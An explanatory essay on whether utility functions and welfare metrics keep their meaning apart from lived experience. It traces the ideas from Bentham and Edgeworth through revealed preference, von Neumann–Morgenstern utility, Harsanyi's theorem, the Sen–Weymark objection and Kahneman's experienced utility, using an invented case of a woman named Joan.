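# Do utility functions and welfare metrics keep their meaning apart from lived human experience?

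## What utility and welfare numbers are, and how they can lose touch with people's lives

Well-being, or welfare, is how good a life is for the person who lives it. Governments, health services and economists put numbers on it so that they can act on it. A national survey produces an average happiness score, a health agency weighs a drug's benefit against its price, and an economist estimates what a new bridge is worth to the people who will cross it. Nobody can measure well-being directly, so each of these numbers comes from something else, such as an answer on a form, a purchase or a statistical model. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about how much the meaning of such a number depends on the experience of the people it describes, and about whether the number keeps that meaning when others build, estimate or pursue it without involving those people.

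The most important words in the definition are "for the person." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but not good for the painting. Health is part of a person's well-being, but not plausibly all of it.

A welfare metric is any number that people use to represent well-being, such as a person's rating of her own life from 0 to 10. Many welfare metrics are proxies, which people measure in place of what they care about because the proxies are easier to observe. For example, a head teacher who cares about learning counts attendance because it is easier to record than what each child understood. The glossary Effective Altruism Concepts gives the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, as an example from health policy. The QALY multiplies each year of life by a value for the person's state of health during that year.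 It is roughly a measure of health, and analysts frequently use it as an indicator of welfare.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank higher. If Tom prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent his ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Such utilities are ordinal, meaning that they give only the order. Cardinal utilities also give the size of the differences, as temperatures do. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps are still equal in Fahrenheit (50, 68 and 86). Replacing an ordinal utility u with f(u) loses no information as long as f is increasing. For a cardinal utility, f(u) must also have the form a·u + b, with a positive.

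The difference determines how the numbers can be used. If Tom's utilities are ordinal, it makes no sense to ask whether he gains more by switching from coffee to tea than from water to coffee. Adding his utilities to someone else's requires that such comparisons make sense and that the two people's utilities share a unit. The definition doesn't mention feeling, so the ranking could come from what Tom chooses, what he enjoys, or what his doctor thinks is good for him.

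### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers usually sort accounts of well-being into three kinds. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces this classification to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and disputes it.

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On their view, nothing benefits a person unless it affects how her life feels to her.

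Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. On the standard version of the theory, a fulfilled desire makes her better off even if she never finds out about it, as when a parent wants a lost child to be alive and the child is.

Objective list theorists hold that several things, such as friendship, knowledge, achievement and, on most lists, pleasure, are good for a person whether or not she wants them. On this view, a life can lack something important even if the person living it feels fine and has no complaints.

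The three theories overlap a good deal in ordinary circumstances. A friendship, for example, is usually pleasant and wanted as well as being on the list. This is partly why people who disagree about theory can share a rough metric, and it also lets researchers leave their theory unstated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many researchers who study happiness through self-reports seem to assume that a life goes well to the extent that the person is contented with it.

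### From pleasure to choice

Utility was originally tied closely to feeling. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham defined it as the property in any object by which it tends to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", all of which he treated as the same thing. Strictly, utility was a property of the object, and pleasure was its effect. Bentham held that something promotes a person's interest when it adds to the sum of their pleasures or reduces the sum of their pains, and that a community's interest is the sum of its members' interests. In a note of 1822, he complained that the word "utility" does not point to pleasure and pain as clearly as "happiness" and "felicity" do, and that this had kept people from accepting his principle.

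In *Mathematical psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", an instrument for measuring pleasure so that it could be summed. It would record the height of a person's pleasure from moment to moment as a curve, "exactly according to the verdict of consciousness" apart from random error. The quantity of happiness between two times is the area between the curve and the zero line, H = ∫ h(t) dt, where h(t) is the height of pleasure at time t and the integral runs from the first time to the second. Edgeworth proposed using the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice as the unit. He took it as an axiom that all such increases are equal, whoever feels them, and admitted that he could not prove it. He also granted that we are each directly aware only of our own increases and have to infer everyone else's, though he hoped that a large number of measurements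 would make up for their poor quality.

Lionel Robbins (1932) objected to comparing satisfaction between people. Most English economists of his day accepted that a person values an additional pound less as her income rises. They concluded that a pound is worth less to a rich man than to a poor one, so redistribution from rich to poor raises total utility as long as production does not suffer. Robbins agreed that one person values further units of a good less as she gets more of it, but he denied that this shows how her satisfaction compares with someone else's. If observers disagree over whether A prefers one thing to another, they can ask A or watch him choose. But neither method can settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, and examining the two men's blood would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction".

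Robbins has a reputation for banning comparisons of utility between people as meaningless. But Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes his 1938 reply to critics, in which he described his politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and agreed that economists should go on assuming that people have equal capacities for satisfaction. He only wanted them to admit that this assumption is ethical and comes from outside their science.

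In the same year Paul Samuelson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, challenged the link between utility and even one person's mind. He argued that once economists had stopped believing in utility as a psychological quantity, using it to explain behaviour was circular. A woman bought an apple because it had more utility for her, and we know it had more utility because she bought it. Yet he found "vestigial traces" of the notion even in the most modern theory of the time, which claimed to have dropped it. His paper led to the revealed preference approach, which begins with observed choices and treats utility as a way of summarising them. Histories of economics often describe the young Samuelson as a behaviourist who wanted to abandon utility altogether. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, finds this misleading because from about the middle of 1938 Samuelson advocated ordinal utility, which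 kept the utility function without treating it as a quantity of pleasure.

*Evolution and Theoretical Implications of the Utility Concept* (Di Foggia, Arrigo and Beccarello, 2025) describes how utility first meant a property of goods, then a state of mind, and then a formal tool of choice theory. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman has since done much to bring some economists back to Bentham's view of utility as feeling. Both the older and newer senses are now in use, and they can give opposite answers.

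In *The Ambiguity of "Utility"*, the economist David Friedman asks the reader to imagine having six months to live. Most people would find those months very unpleasant if they knew, so if utility means happiness, they have more of it when death comes as a surprise. But many would choose to be warned, because they have things to say to their children or work they want to finish, and if utility is defined by what people choose, the warning gives them more of it. Friedman points out that economists who tell governments to abolish tariffs frequently assume, without always saying so, that what raises utility in the sense of choice will also raise it in the sense of happiness.

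### Five numbers for one woman

An invented example illustrates the variety of these numbers. Joan is fifty-six and keeps the books for a builders' merchant. She has had moderate lower back pain for six years, and her doctors do not expect it to stop. She sings in a choir on Thursdays. Her figures are also invented, but people do calculate numbers of each of these kinds.

An economist studies the choices a worker makes. When her employer offered her a four-day week for a fifth less pay, she took it, and she later turned down a better-paid job that would have meant a long drive. If her choices meet certain consistency conditions, called axioms, the economist can construct a utility function that assigns, say, 70 to the short week and 55 to the long one.

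Suppose a psychologist gives a woman a phone that prompts her every waking hour to rate how she feels from −10 to +10. One day she reports ten hours at +2, four at −3 and two at +4. Multiplying each rating by its number of hours and adding the results gives 16. This is an hourly approximation of Edgeworth's measure of total happiness, the area under a curve of happiness over time.

A national survey asks how satisfied she is with her life as a whole, from 0 to 10. She answers 7.

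At the hospital, Joan fills in a health questionnaire and ticks "moderate pain". A statistical model called a value set turns her answers into one number, where 1 is full health and 0 is dead. It scores her health at 0.8, so ten years of her life count as eight quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). The model's builders fitted it to the judgements of members of the public who imagined being in various states of health, and few of them have had back trouble like Joan's.

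Finally, the local council has her age, income, postcode and household size. A model trained on other people's survey answers predicts that her life satisfaction is 6.1. Nobody at the council has asked her, and its records contain nothing about her back or the choir.

Suppose a new tablet halves Joan's pain but leaves her drowsy until noon. If the hospital's questionnaire covers pain and not drowsiness, her health-state value rises to 0.9. The hourly total could rise or fall, depending on how unpleasant the drowsiness is. Her answer to the survey may not change, and the council's prediction will not, because its data do not include prescriptions. After a month Joan stops taking the tablet because she keeps making mistakes in the accounts, so the economist ranks living with the pain above taking the tablet. Even with no mistakes in the arithmetic, an agency that used health-state values would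 call the tablet a success, while the economist would call it a failure.

### Four questions about each number

When people argue over whether numbers like these are meaningful, they tend to run four questions together.

One question is whether the number refers to anything that Joan lives through. The psychologist's 16 does, because it refers to hours she lived through on a Tuesday. The economist's 70 may not, because if utility only summarises a ranking, 70 is not an amount of anything in Joan's life, and 700 would have worked as well. The hospital's 0.8 refers primarily to what strangers thought of a state they had read a few words about. The council's 6.1 is a guess at the answer Joan would give if asked.

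Whether the number refers to Joan's experience is a separate question from whether it is good evidence of how she fares. Where poverty makes people miserable, a record of pay is some evidence of misery, even though it doesn't refer to a feeling. A person's rating of last month's pain does refer to an experience, but it is poor evidence if their memory is faulty. Evidence about a group may also be worth little for one of its members. The council's model could be nearly right on average for a thousand women with Joan's records and still be far off for Joan. What counts as right also depends on the theory of well-being. A hedonist would check the 6.1 against how she feels from hour to hour, a desire theorist would check it against what she wants, and an objective list theorist would want to know about the choir.

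Answers are also hard to compare between people. Joan's neighbour Colin answers 7 too, but he may give a 7 to a life that Joan would call a 5. This is Robbins's difficulty applied to surveys. Health-state values avoid it only because their designers decided that everyone who ticks the same boxes should get the same 0.8. That shared 0.8 is no evidence that moderate pain is as bad for Colin as it is for Joan. Even Joan's own answers may not be comparable over time, if she has come to mean something different by 7 since her back began to hurt.

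A utility or welfare number can also become inaccurate when somebody tries to raise it. Suppose the hospital earns a bonus for every patient whose health-state value goes up. It can earn the bonus by treating backs, but also by handing out the questionnaire an hour after the painkillers or letting nurses suggest that the pain is only slight today. The council faces a subtler problem. Suppose its model gives homeowners higher scores because homeowners in the survey reported more satisfaction. Some of them may have been more satisfied to begin with, or may have bought their houses out of good, secure wages. If the council helps Joan get a mortgage in order to raise her score, the score will go up the day she signs, even if she lies awake worrying about the repayments.

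## The view that utility only summarises preferences

The economist's 70 for Joan's four-day week may not measure anything in her life, and many economists say it was never meant to. To them, a utility function is a compact record of what a person prefers, and it serves that purpose whatever she feels. If an employer knows that Joan ranks the four-day week above the five-day week, and both above the better-paid job with the long drive, he can predict which offers she'll accept. Knowing how contented she feels on her free day would not change those predictions.

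Much of economics needs only rankings of preferences. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, concedes this although he regards happiness as the only thing of ultimate value. An economist can use a shopper's ranking of possible purchases to work out how much she will buy at each price, then add up these amounts across all shoppers to get market demand. This doesn't require knowing how strongly anyone feels or comparing one shopper with another.

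The evidence is also public. If Joan buys apples when she could have afforded pears, she reveals a preference for apples, and if she is consistent, she won't buy pears on another day when the apples are still within her budget. Anyone with her receipts can check this. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, quotes Samuelson's strict 1947 version of this standard, that an assumption about consumers either restricts the data or "is meaningless". Because the view includes no claim about why people want things, it easily accommodates Friedman's dying patients, who would choose to be warned even though the warning will make them miserable.

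### Getting a number out of gambles

A ranking does not show how far apart its items are. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to recover the distances without asking about feelings. A person has to rank gambles as well as outcomes that are certain, and her ranking has to meet four conditions, which *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) sets out.

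Completeness requires that, given any two gambles, Joan either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if she ranks one gamble at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, she ranks the first at least as high as the third. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that the slightest chance of them outweighs everything else. If she ranks A above B and B above C, she ranks some mixture of A and C above B and some other mixture below it. Independence requires that mixing the same extra possibility into two gambles in the same proportion doesn't change how she ranks them. If she prefers a concert ticket to a theatre ticket, she also prefers a coin toss between the concert ticket and a book token to a coin toss between the theatre ticket and the token.

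Let A be the four-day week, B the five-day week and C the job with the long drive. The economist sets u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. He offers Joan a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives her A with probability p and C otherwise. She gambles when p is nearly 1 and takes B when p is nearly 0. If she is indifferent at p = 0.7, then u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

We can also use the number to predict how she will treat other gambles. Suppose the same procedure gives a fourth job, D, a utility of 0.2, and someone offers Joan an even chance of B or D. She regards B as equivalent to a 0.7 chance of A, and D as equivalent to a 0.2 chance of A, so she regards the offer as equivalent to a 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45 chance of A, which is the average of the two utilities. Anyone who meets the four conditions therefore chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, which is the sum of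 the possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability.

The economist chose 1 and 0 for convenience. He could equally have given C 20 and A 70, and then Joan's answer would have put B at 20 + 0.7 × 50 = 55. These are the same 70 and 55 that she had before. Rescaling of this kind never changes which gamble has the higher expected utility, so these utilities are cardinal, as temperatures are. Her choices determine the ratios between differences, but not the zero or the unit. On both scales, the gap between A and B is three-sevenths of the gap between B and C. The scale can also include outcomes beyond the original range. If Joan is indifferent between A and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of something better than A and a 0.2 chance of C, the better outcome gets 1/0.8 = 1.25 on the first scale.

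This partly answers a complaint about ordinal utility. Ng asks the reader to compare their present situation, the same situation plus an ant bite, and being thrown into boiling water. A ranking cannot show that the drop from the bite to the boiling water is obviously far larger than the drop from no bite to the bite, but choices between gambles can. If you would accept at most a one-in-a-million risk of the boiling water to avoid the bite, the larger drop is 999,999 times the smaller one. This comparison does not require asking how much either would hurt.

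But Joan's 0.7 has two possible explanations. She may find the five-day week nearly as good as the four-day week, or she may dislike risk and be willing to give up a lot to be sure of avoiding the long drive. We can't tell which from her choices between gambles. If utility only summarises preferences, there is no difference between the two explanations to find, and much of the dispute is about whether that is right.

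### Economics without minds

In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defend an uncompromising form of the view in reply to neuroeconomists, who bring brain scans and psychological experiments into economics. Pesendorfer lists the claims at issue in his slides for a talk, *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*. One is that psychological and physiological evidence refutes standard economic models. Another is that welfare economics cannot rest on behaviour, because behaviour and well-being are distinct.

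Gul and Pesendorfer reply that economists built their models only to explain choices. Economists can use ordinary choice data to decide between two models that predict different choices. If the models predict the same choices, a brain scan that favours one of them doesn't help economists explain choices. Gul and Pesendorfer accept that economists may draw hypotheses from psychology, but they think a model should contain only what affects which option people choose, not how people arrive at it.

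Gul and Pesendorfer extend this view to welfare. In standard welfare economics, they argue, economists take people's preferences as given and assess how well institutions satisfy them. Economists who base welfare analysis on neuroscience instead advise people to change their preferences, or advise someone in authority to intervene, which Gul and Pesendorfer call "a form of social activism". The blog Noahpinion (2015) quotes the passage and rejects the contrast, because economists have to decide how to combine different people's utilities, and data on choices don't justify giving everyone's equal weight. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that standard economics already has content that no choice procedure could reveal, so economists use other kinds of evidence whether they admit it or not.

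The defence is hard to fault as an account of prediction, at least where the aim is only to predict choices. It is much weaker on welfare. Refusing to second-guess Joan's preferences protects her from meddlers, but it doesn't settle what a council should do when a plan suits her and not Colin.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi thought the theory of gambles could also settle that question. In 1955 he published a theorem that seems to derive the utilitarian practice of adding up people's welfare from premises that don't mention adding.

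Harsanyi assumed that each person's ranking of gambles meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that the overall ranking, which orders gambles by how good they are all things considered, meets them too. He also assumed the ex ante Pareto principle, where "ex ante" means before anyone knows how the gamble turns out. Under this principle, if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Harsanyi proved that people's utilities can then be scaled so that one gamble is better overall than another exactly when it has the higher sum of expected utilities.

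Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a short version of the proof. They set Joan's and Colin's utilities at 0 for their worst outcomes and 1 for their best. On the overall scale, the outcome in which both have their worst is 0, and the outcome in which both have their best is 1. V(a, b) is the overall value of an outcome that gives Joan utility a and Colin utility b.

Imagine two lotteries, each decided by a coin. In the joint lottery, heads gives Joan a and Colin b, while tails leaves both at 0. In the split lottery, heads gives Joan a and leaves Colin at 0, while tails gives Colin b and leaves Joan at 0. Joan has an even chance of a or 0 in either lottery, and Colin has an even chance of b or 0, so neither of them minds which one takes place. By the Pareto principle the lotteries are equally good overall. Since V(0, 0) = 0, it follows that

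½V(a, b) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b).

Joan regards utility a as equivalent to a chance a of her best outcome, and Colin stays at 0 throughout, so V(a, 0) = a·V(1, 0). By the same reasoning V(0, b) = b·V(0, 1). Putting these in and doubling both sides gives

V(a, b) = a·V(1, 0) + b·V(0, 1).

This is a weighted sum of the two utilities. The unit of each person's scale is arbitrary, so we can multiply Joan's utilities by V(1, 0) and Colin's by V(0, 1), which absorbs the weights and leaves a plain sum. The addition comes from the arithmetic of probability. The argument assumes that any outcome for Joan can occur together with any outcome for Colin. Harsanyi did not state this assumption explicitly until 1992.

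A critic who values equality for its own sake can reject the step with the two lotteries, even though neither Joan nor Colin minds which lottery is used. If a and b are equal, the joint lottery leaves them equally well off however the coin lands, while the split lottery guarantees that one ends up worse off than the other.

### The Sen–Weymark objection

Harsanyi's premises do not assume hedonism, although Samuelson, according to Greaves in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, hailed his results as "the resurrection for ethics of additive hedonism". The economist Amartya Sen objected that the conclusion is not utilitarian either, because utilitarians add up well-being, whereas Harsanyi added up numbers that he had constructed to represent how people rank gambles. John Weymark later formalised the objection. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) quote Sen's judgement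 that the result is "primarily a representation theorem".

If u puts Joan's outcomes in the right order, so does the square root of u, but only the average of u predicts her choices between gambles. Sen and Weymark ask why a measure of how well her life goes must have this property.

Suppose policy X gives Joan and Colin utilities of 0.49 each, and policy Y gives Joan 0.9 and Colin 0.09. Y has the larger sum, 0.99 against 0.98, so by Harsanyi's theorem Y is better. But suppose a person's well-being is the square root of her utility. Then X gives each of them a well-being of 0.7, for a total of 1.40, and Y gives Joan about 0.95 and Colin 0.3, for a total of about 1.25. A utilitarian who adds up well-being should therefore choose X.

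The two answers differ because of an attitude to risk. A person offered a choice between 0.49 units of utility for certain and an even chance of 0.9 or 0.09 takes the gamble, because its expected utility is 0.495. But the gamble gives her 0.62 units of well-being on average, when she could have had 0.70 for certain. She is reckless with her own well-being, and adding up utilities like hers applies the same recklessness to dividing well-being between people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk work through the opposite case, in which utility is the square root of well-being and people are cautious. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have the same total as one with 10 and one with nothing, but the equal division has the larger sum of utilities (4.47 against 3.16). The theorem then supports prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk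 think the theorem is important even if Sen is right, because it links the correct attitude to risk with the correct attitude to inequality.

Harsanyi replied that if Sen accepted the premises, he would have to choose policies by adding up these utilities anyway, and that refusing to call them welfare was a "camouflage operation". Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point, though she also argues that he was right not to accept it.

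One way to close the gap is a principle that the philosopher John Broome named Bernoulli's hypothesis, which holds that one gamble is better for a person than another exactly when it gives her more well-being on average. If that is true, utility must rise in a straight line with well-being, and the square root in the example is impossible. The principle is hard to believe at first sight, because it implies that an even chance of doubling your well-being or losing it all is as good for you as keeping what you have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk support it indirectly. They argue that if it makes no moral difference which person has which level of well-being, then utility must depend on well-being in the same way for everyone, and everyone must share one attitude to this kind of risk. Risk neutrality looks like the least arbitrary attitude, but that seems a weak reason to choose it, since someone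 who thinks caution is sensible can say that everyone should be equally cautious.

Greaves instead compares well-being to the size of a box. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through a door, but "twice as big" could refer to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. She argues that before decision theory, people who talked about amounts of well-being had not settled on one such measure, so Harsanyi was free to choose one and was not confusing utility with some already defined quantity of well-being. Broome had made a related proposal. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) accepts that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse had noticed a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still finds their solution inadequate on normative grounds.

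Greaves's reply works only if nothing else has already fixed the size of a difference in well-being, and several other things might. Edgeworth counted noticeable increases in pleasure. Health economists ask how many years in one state would be worth a year in another, which assumes that the value of years adds up. People can also judge directly that one change in outcome would be a bigger gain than another. A hedonist who thinks the intensity of pain is a real quantity will say that the question about the square root has an answer, and that gambles are the wrong way to find it.

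Mongin and Pivato (2018) emphasise a difficulty that would remain even if everyone agreed on what well-being means. Harsanyi's theorems concern gambles with known probabilities, and they do not extend well to the framework economists usually prefer, the statistician Leonard Savage's, in which people form their own probabilities. Joan and Colin might both favour a bet only because they disagree about the odds, and it isn't clear that their shared preference should then matter much.

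### Satisfied preferences as well-being itself

Desire theorists hold that well-being consists in getting what you prefer. If they are right, these difficulties would look different. Utility would then refer to how well a person is doing without referring to any feeling, because, as Fumagalli (2025) points out in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, a preference can be satisfied without any feeling of satisfaction. The desire theorists' claim is stronger than the claim that preferences are evidence of well-being. Preferences could be good evidence simply because people look after their own interests and usually know what those are.

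Preferences based on mistakes are an obvious problem for this view. When Joan asked for the tablet, she didn't know that it would leave her drowsy until noon. She got what she preferred and was worse off. People also settle for less when they have grown used to having little.

Other preferences involve no mistake but concern things too remote from a person's own life to count towards their welfare. In *Reasons and Persons* Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease and strongly wanting him to be cured. Much later, when Parfit has forgotten the meeting, the stranger recovers. It is odd to say that Parfit's own life went better that day.

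Preferences about people close to us raise a harder version of the problem. If Joan gives up the choir to drive her sister to hospital every Thursday, knowing exactly what she is losing, she seems to make a sacrifice. But she prefers to do it, so on this theory she isn't worse off overall and hasn't sacrificed anything. Preferences can also be spiteful. Harsanyi, who favoured a preference theory, wanted to exclude those arising from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Some philosophers object that this confuses what is good for a person with what is morally good.

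The usual reply to the problem of mistakes is to count only informed preferences, such as Joan's after a month on the tablet, but not the one she had in the doctor's surgery. Some theorists go further and ask what she would want if she had complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning. Critics answer that such a being would be so unlike Joan that we could learn little about her good from its wishes. Fumagalli, in *Philosophy of Science*, agrees that this idealised version is untenable. He defends a more modest one, in which preferences must be reasonably consistent and rest on accurate information about the options, with the exact standard depending on the choice.

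Even the modest version may assume too much about people. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* argues that economists who clean up people's inconsistent choices imagine a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. If Joan chooses whichever of fruit and cake the canteen puts first, there may be no rational agent inside her with a settled preference between them.

Fumagalli replies that an economist can test whether preferences are informed and consistent without assuming that the person who holds them is conscious. He cites a rule from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, under which one option is better for Joan than another if she never chooses the other when both are available. When her choice changes with the order of the dishes, the economist doesn't rank them unless he can show that she misunderstood the options. The rule often yields a range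 of values. If the amount she would pay for a chair varies with how the seller phrases the question, the lowest and highest amounts are bounds on its value to her. Bernheim concedes that when choices are widely inconsistent, the method may not distinguish much between options.

Critics can still object that finding out what Joan would prefer is different from finding out what is good for her. Fumagalli answers that satisfying informed and consistent preferences tends to serve people better. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what she started with, but poorer. But satisfying such preferences would also tend to serve people better if they were only good evidence of well-being. Fumagalli adds that doubtful cases, such as remote or unnoticed satisfactions, shouldn't outweigh the many cases that nobody disputes. In those undisputed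 cases, however, people mostly know that they have got what they wanted and are glad of it. A hedonist would count these as gains too, so they can't show which theory is right. Better information doesn't help with the stranger Parfit met either, since Parfit could know everything about him and still want him cured.

### Comparing Joan with Colin

Whichever version of the view is right, a council that wants to add up Joan's and Colin's utilities needs to know how many of his units equal one of hers. It can't learn this from how either of them chooses between gambles for themselves. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle it either, because it guarantees only that some pair of scales will give the right sum. Greaves notes that even if utility rises in a straight line with well-being, the theorem by itself yields only a weighted sum of well-being, and the weights could favour Colin.

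Some economists avoid the problem by recommending only changes that benefit someone and harm nobody. Ng points out that this leaves them unable to judge most policies. An economist who refuses to compare people couldn't call it a loss if a few very rich and selfish people became slightly richer while almost everyone else became much poorer.

Harsanyi proposed imagining an observer who compares two policies by asking which he would prefer if he had an equal chance of becoming anyone affected, such as Joan or Colin, and would take on that person's body and tastes. If he respects each person's own ranking and meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, his preferences again correspond to a sum of utilities. But nobody can choose to become someone else, so no purchase or job application could reveal such a preference. Sen made this point in an imaginary dialogue. When the speaker who represents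 Sen is asked to relate his welfare numbers to observed behaviour, he replies that he can't do that with Harsanyi's numbers either, and that both of them are presumably relying on introspection.

Harsanyi also answered that the comparisons need not be factual. Someone who decides rationally under uncertainty acts as if she had assigned probabilities, even when she has little evidence for them. Similarly, someone whose moral choices satisfy his premises acts as if she had compared people's utilities. Such comparisons describe the person making the decision and don't establish whether Colin actually gains more than Joan.

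Ng returns to Edgeworth's unit, the smallest improvement that a person can notice, and tries to prove from a more basic axiom that everyone's units count equally. The axiom is that if half the population noticeably prefers one option and no one noticeably prefers the other, the first option is better for society. Suppose that, in a society of four people, the first and second become better off by an amount just too small to notice, and the third and fourth become worse off by the same kind of amount. Ng's axiom, together with an assumption that social welfare has no sudden jumps, implies that social welfare is unchanged. It is also unchanged if the first and third people then gain a step of this kind and the second and fourth lose one. The second and third people are now back where they started, while the first has gained two steps and the fourth has lost two. One person's steps therefore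 count for exactly as much as another's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out the awkward consequence that, if each noticeable step is an equal amount of well-being, a more sensitive person gains more than others from the same rise in income. Ng's method also makes the comparison depend on what people can perceive, which a theory based only on choices was supposed to avoid.

### Pearce's charge

Pearce thinks welfare economics went wrong by trying to do without feelings. He writes that a welfare economics that treats thoughts and feelings as meaningless is like the television comedy *Seinfeld*, "a show about nothing".

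Pearce imagines choosing between two options for five kindergarten children. Four prefer x and one prefers y, so he leans towards x. He then learns that each of the four gets to choose 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y. The fifth child has a fatal illness, and she will die slowly and in terror under x but be treated and recover under y. Pearce switches to y at once. None of the five rankings has changed, so someone who held that rankings contain all the relevant information would have no reason to switch.

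A defender of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities can partly answer this. The four children would presumably refuse any real risk of death to get one more toy, so on a scale from death to health the extra toy is worth almost nothing to each of them. But to conclude that the fifth child's life outweighs four toys, the defender must also assume that the distance from death to health matters about as much for her as for the others. Pearce makes that assumption because he has some idea of what dying in terror is like for a child, which is not information contained in the children's preferences.

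Pearce's main target is Kenneth Arrow, who wrote in 1950 that a person's tastes "are completely described by a suitable preference pattern". Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a social ranking can meet four conditions together. The conditions require the rule to handle every possible set of rankings, follow unanimous preferences, give nobody the power to dictate, and rank any two options solely by how people rank those two. Many economists read the result as undermining the idea of social welfare. Pearce objects that the fourth condition discards evidence of how strongly people prefer one option to another. If Joan ranks x above y with ten other options between them, she may strongly prefer x. Sen was more doubtful, because the ten options could also be close together in value.

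Pearce does not want to discard rankings. He describes a ranking as a shadow cast by each person's experience of the options, and when a ranking is all he has, he would study it for hints about that experience.

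## The view that welfare numbers must measure experience

If a ranking only reflects a person's experience, as Pearce thinks, it seems better to measure the experience itself. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, imagine a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. The left one gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast, but he forgets the pain by the next morning, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. An economist who saw only his choices would give both toasters the same utility, although only one of them hurts him.

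The economist has found the man's decision utility, which is the weight an outcome has in his choices. The toasters differ in their experienced utility, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an outcome is while he lives through it. Some people think only experienced utility measures how well he is doing. On their view, a number that would stay the same whether or not the shock hurt does not measure anyone's welfare.

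The economist Richard Layard supports this view by arguing that people can explain why health is good, since illness hurts and stops people enjoying life, but can give no further reason why happiness is good. He concludes that happiness is the ultimate goal and that health and freedom are means to it. Adler (2013), in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, replies that something can be good in itself and also useful. Happiness improves people's health, but nobody infers from this that happiness is only a means to health.

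Adler thinks there is a better argument, which Layard doesn't use. Whatever makes Joan's life go better must be good for Joan, so it can't be too remote from her. This is why the recovery of a stranger Parfit has forgotten seems to do nothing for Parfit. The philosopher Shelly Kagan observes that facts about a person's mind are certainly facts about that person, but it is much less clear that facts about anything outside her mind are. Adler answers that a person's body isn't remote from her either, and nor, he thinks, is her success in pursuing her goals, gaining knowledge and forming relationships. But this shows only that such things aren't too remote to affect her welfare. A hedonist can agree that a harmless cyst is part of Joan's body and still ask how it could make her life worse if she never feels it.

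### Adding up moments

Kahneman and his co-authors build their theory from instant utility, which is how good or bad a person feels at a given moment. If Joan's choir gives a concert, her instant utility rises and falls during the evening. The evening's predicted utility is what she expected it to be like, and its remembered utility is how she rates it afterward. Researchers calculate its total utility by applying a rule to the record of her moments. Joan never reports this total, and it can differ from her memory of the evening. In experiments with cold water and with colonoscopies, for example, many people remembered an unpleasant episode as less bad when it lasted longer but ended more gently.

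The rule depends on three assumptions. One is that the measure of each moment is complete, meaning it includes every effect of earlier events and every hope or fear about later ones. For example, whether Joan would enjoy a long walk this afternoon depends on whether she spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. The theory allows for this because it adds up how she feels during the walk, and any tiredness from tennis is already part of how she feels.

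A moment must also count the same whenever it occurs. Economists usually let people discount the future, since people making choices care more about what will happen soon. Kahneman and colleagues argue that total utility isn't assessed from any particular date, so an hour of pain counts equally whether it comes this week or in ten years. This matters most for habits that are pleasant now and harmful later, which discounting makes look better than they are.

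Finally, the moments must be independent, in the sense that if one stretch of experience is better than another, it remains better whatever comes before or after it. The formal version adds two modest conditions. Attaching a neutral stretch, neither good nor bad, leaves the total unchanged, and raising instant utility at any moment never lowers the total. Given some technical assumptions, the authors prove that these conditions hold exactly when we can rank stretches of experience by

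U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is instant utility at time t. The function v converts ratings into amounts that we can add. It never falls as u rises, and v(0) = 0. If equal steps on the rating scale already stand for equal differences in feeling, v is unnecessary, and U is the area under Edgeworth's curve.

Over five hours on Monday, Joan has two hours at +6 and three at −1. Over five hours on Tuesday, she stays at +2. If the ratings are cardinal, Monday's total is 2 × 6 + 3 × (−1) = 9 and Tuesday's is 5 × 2 = 10, so Tuesday is better. Monday would still total 9 if the bad hours had come first, or if Joan had slept through a sixth hour at 0.

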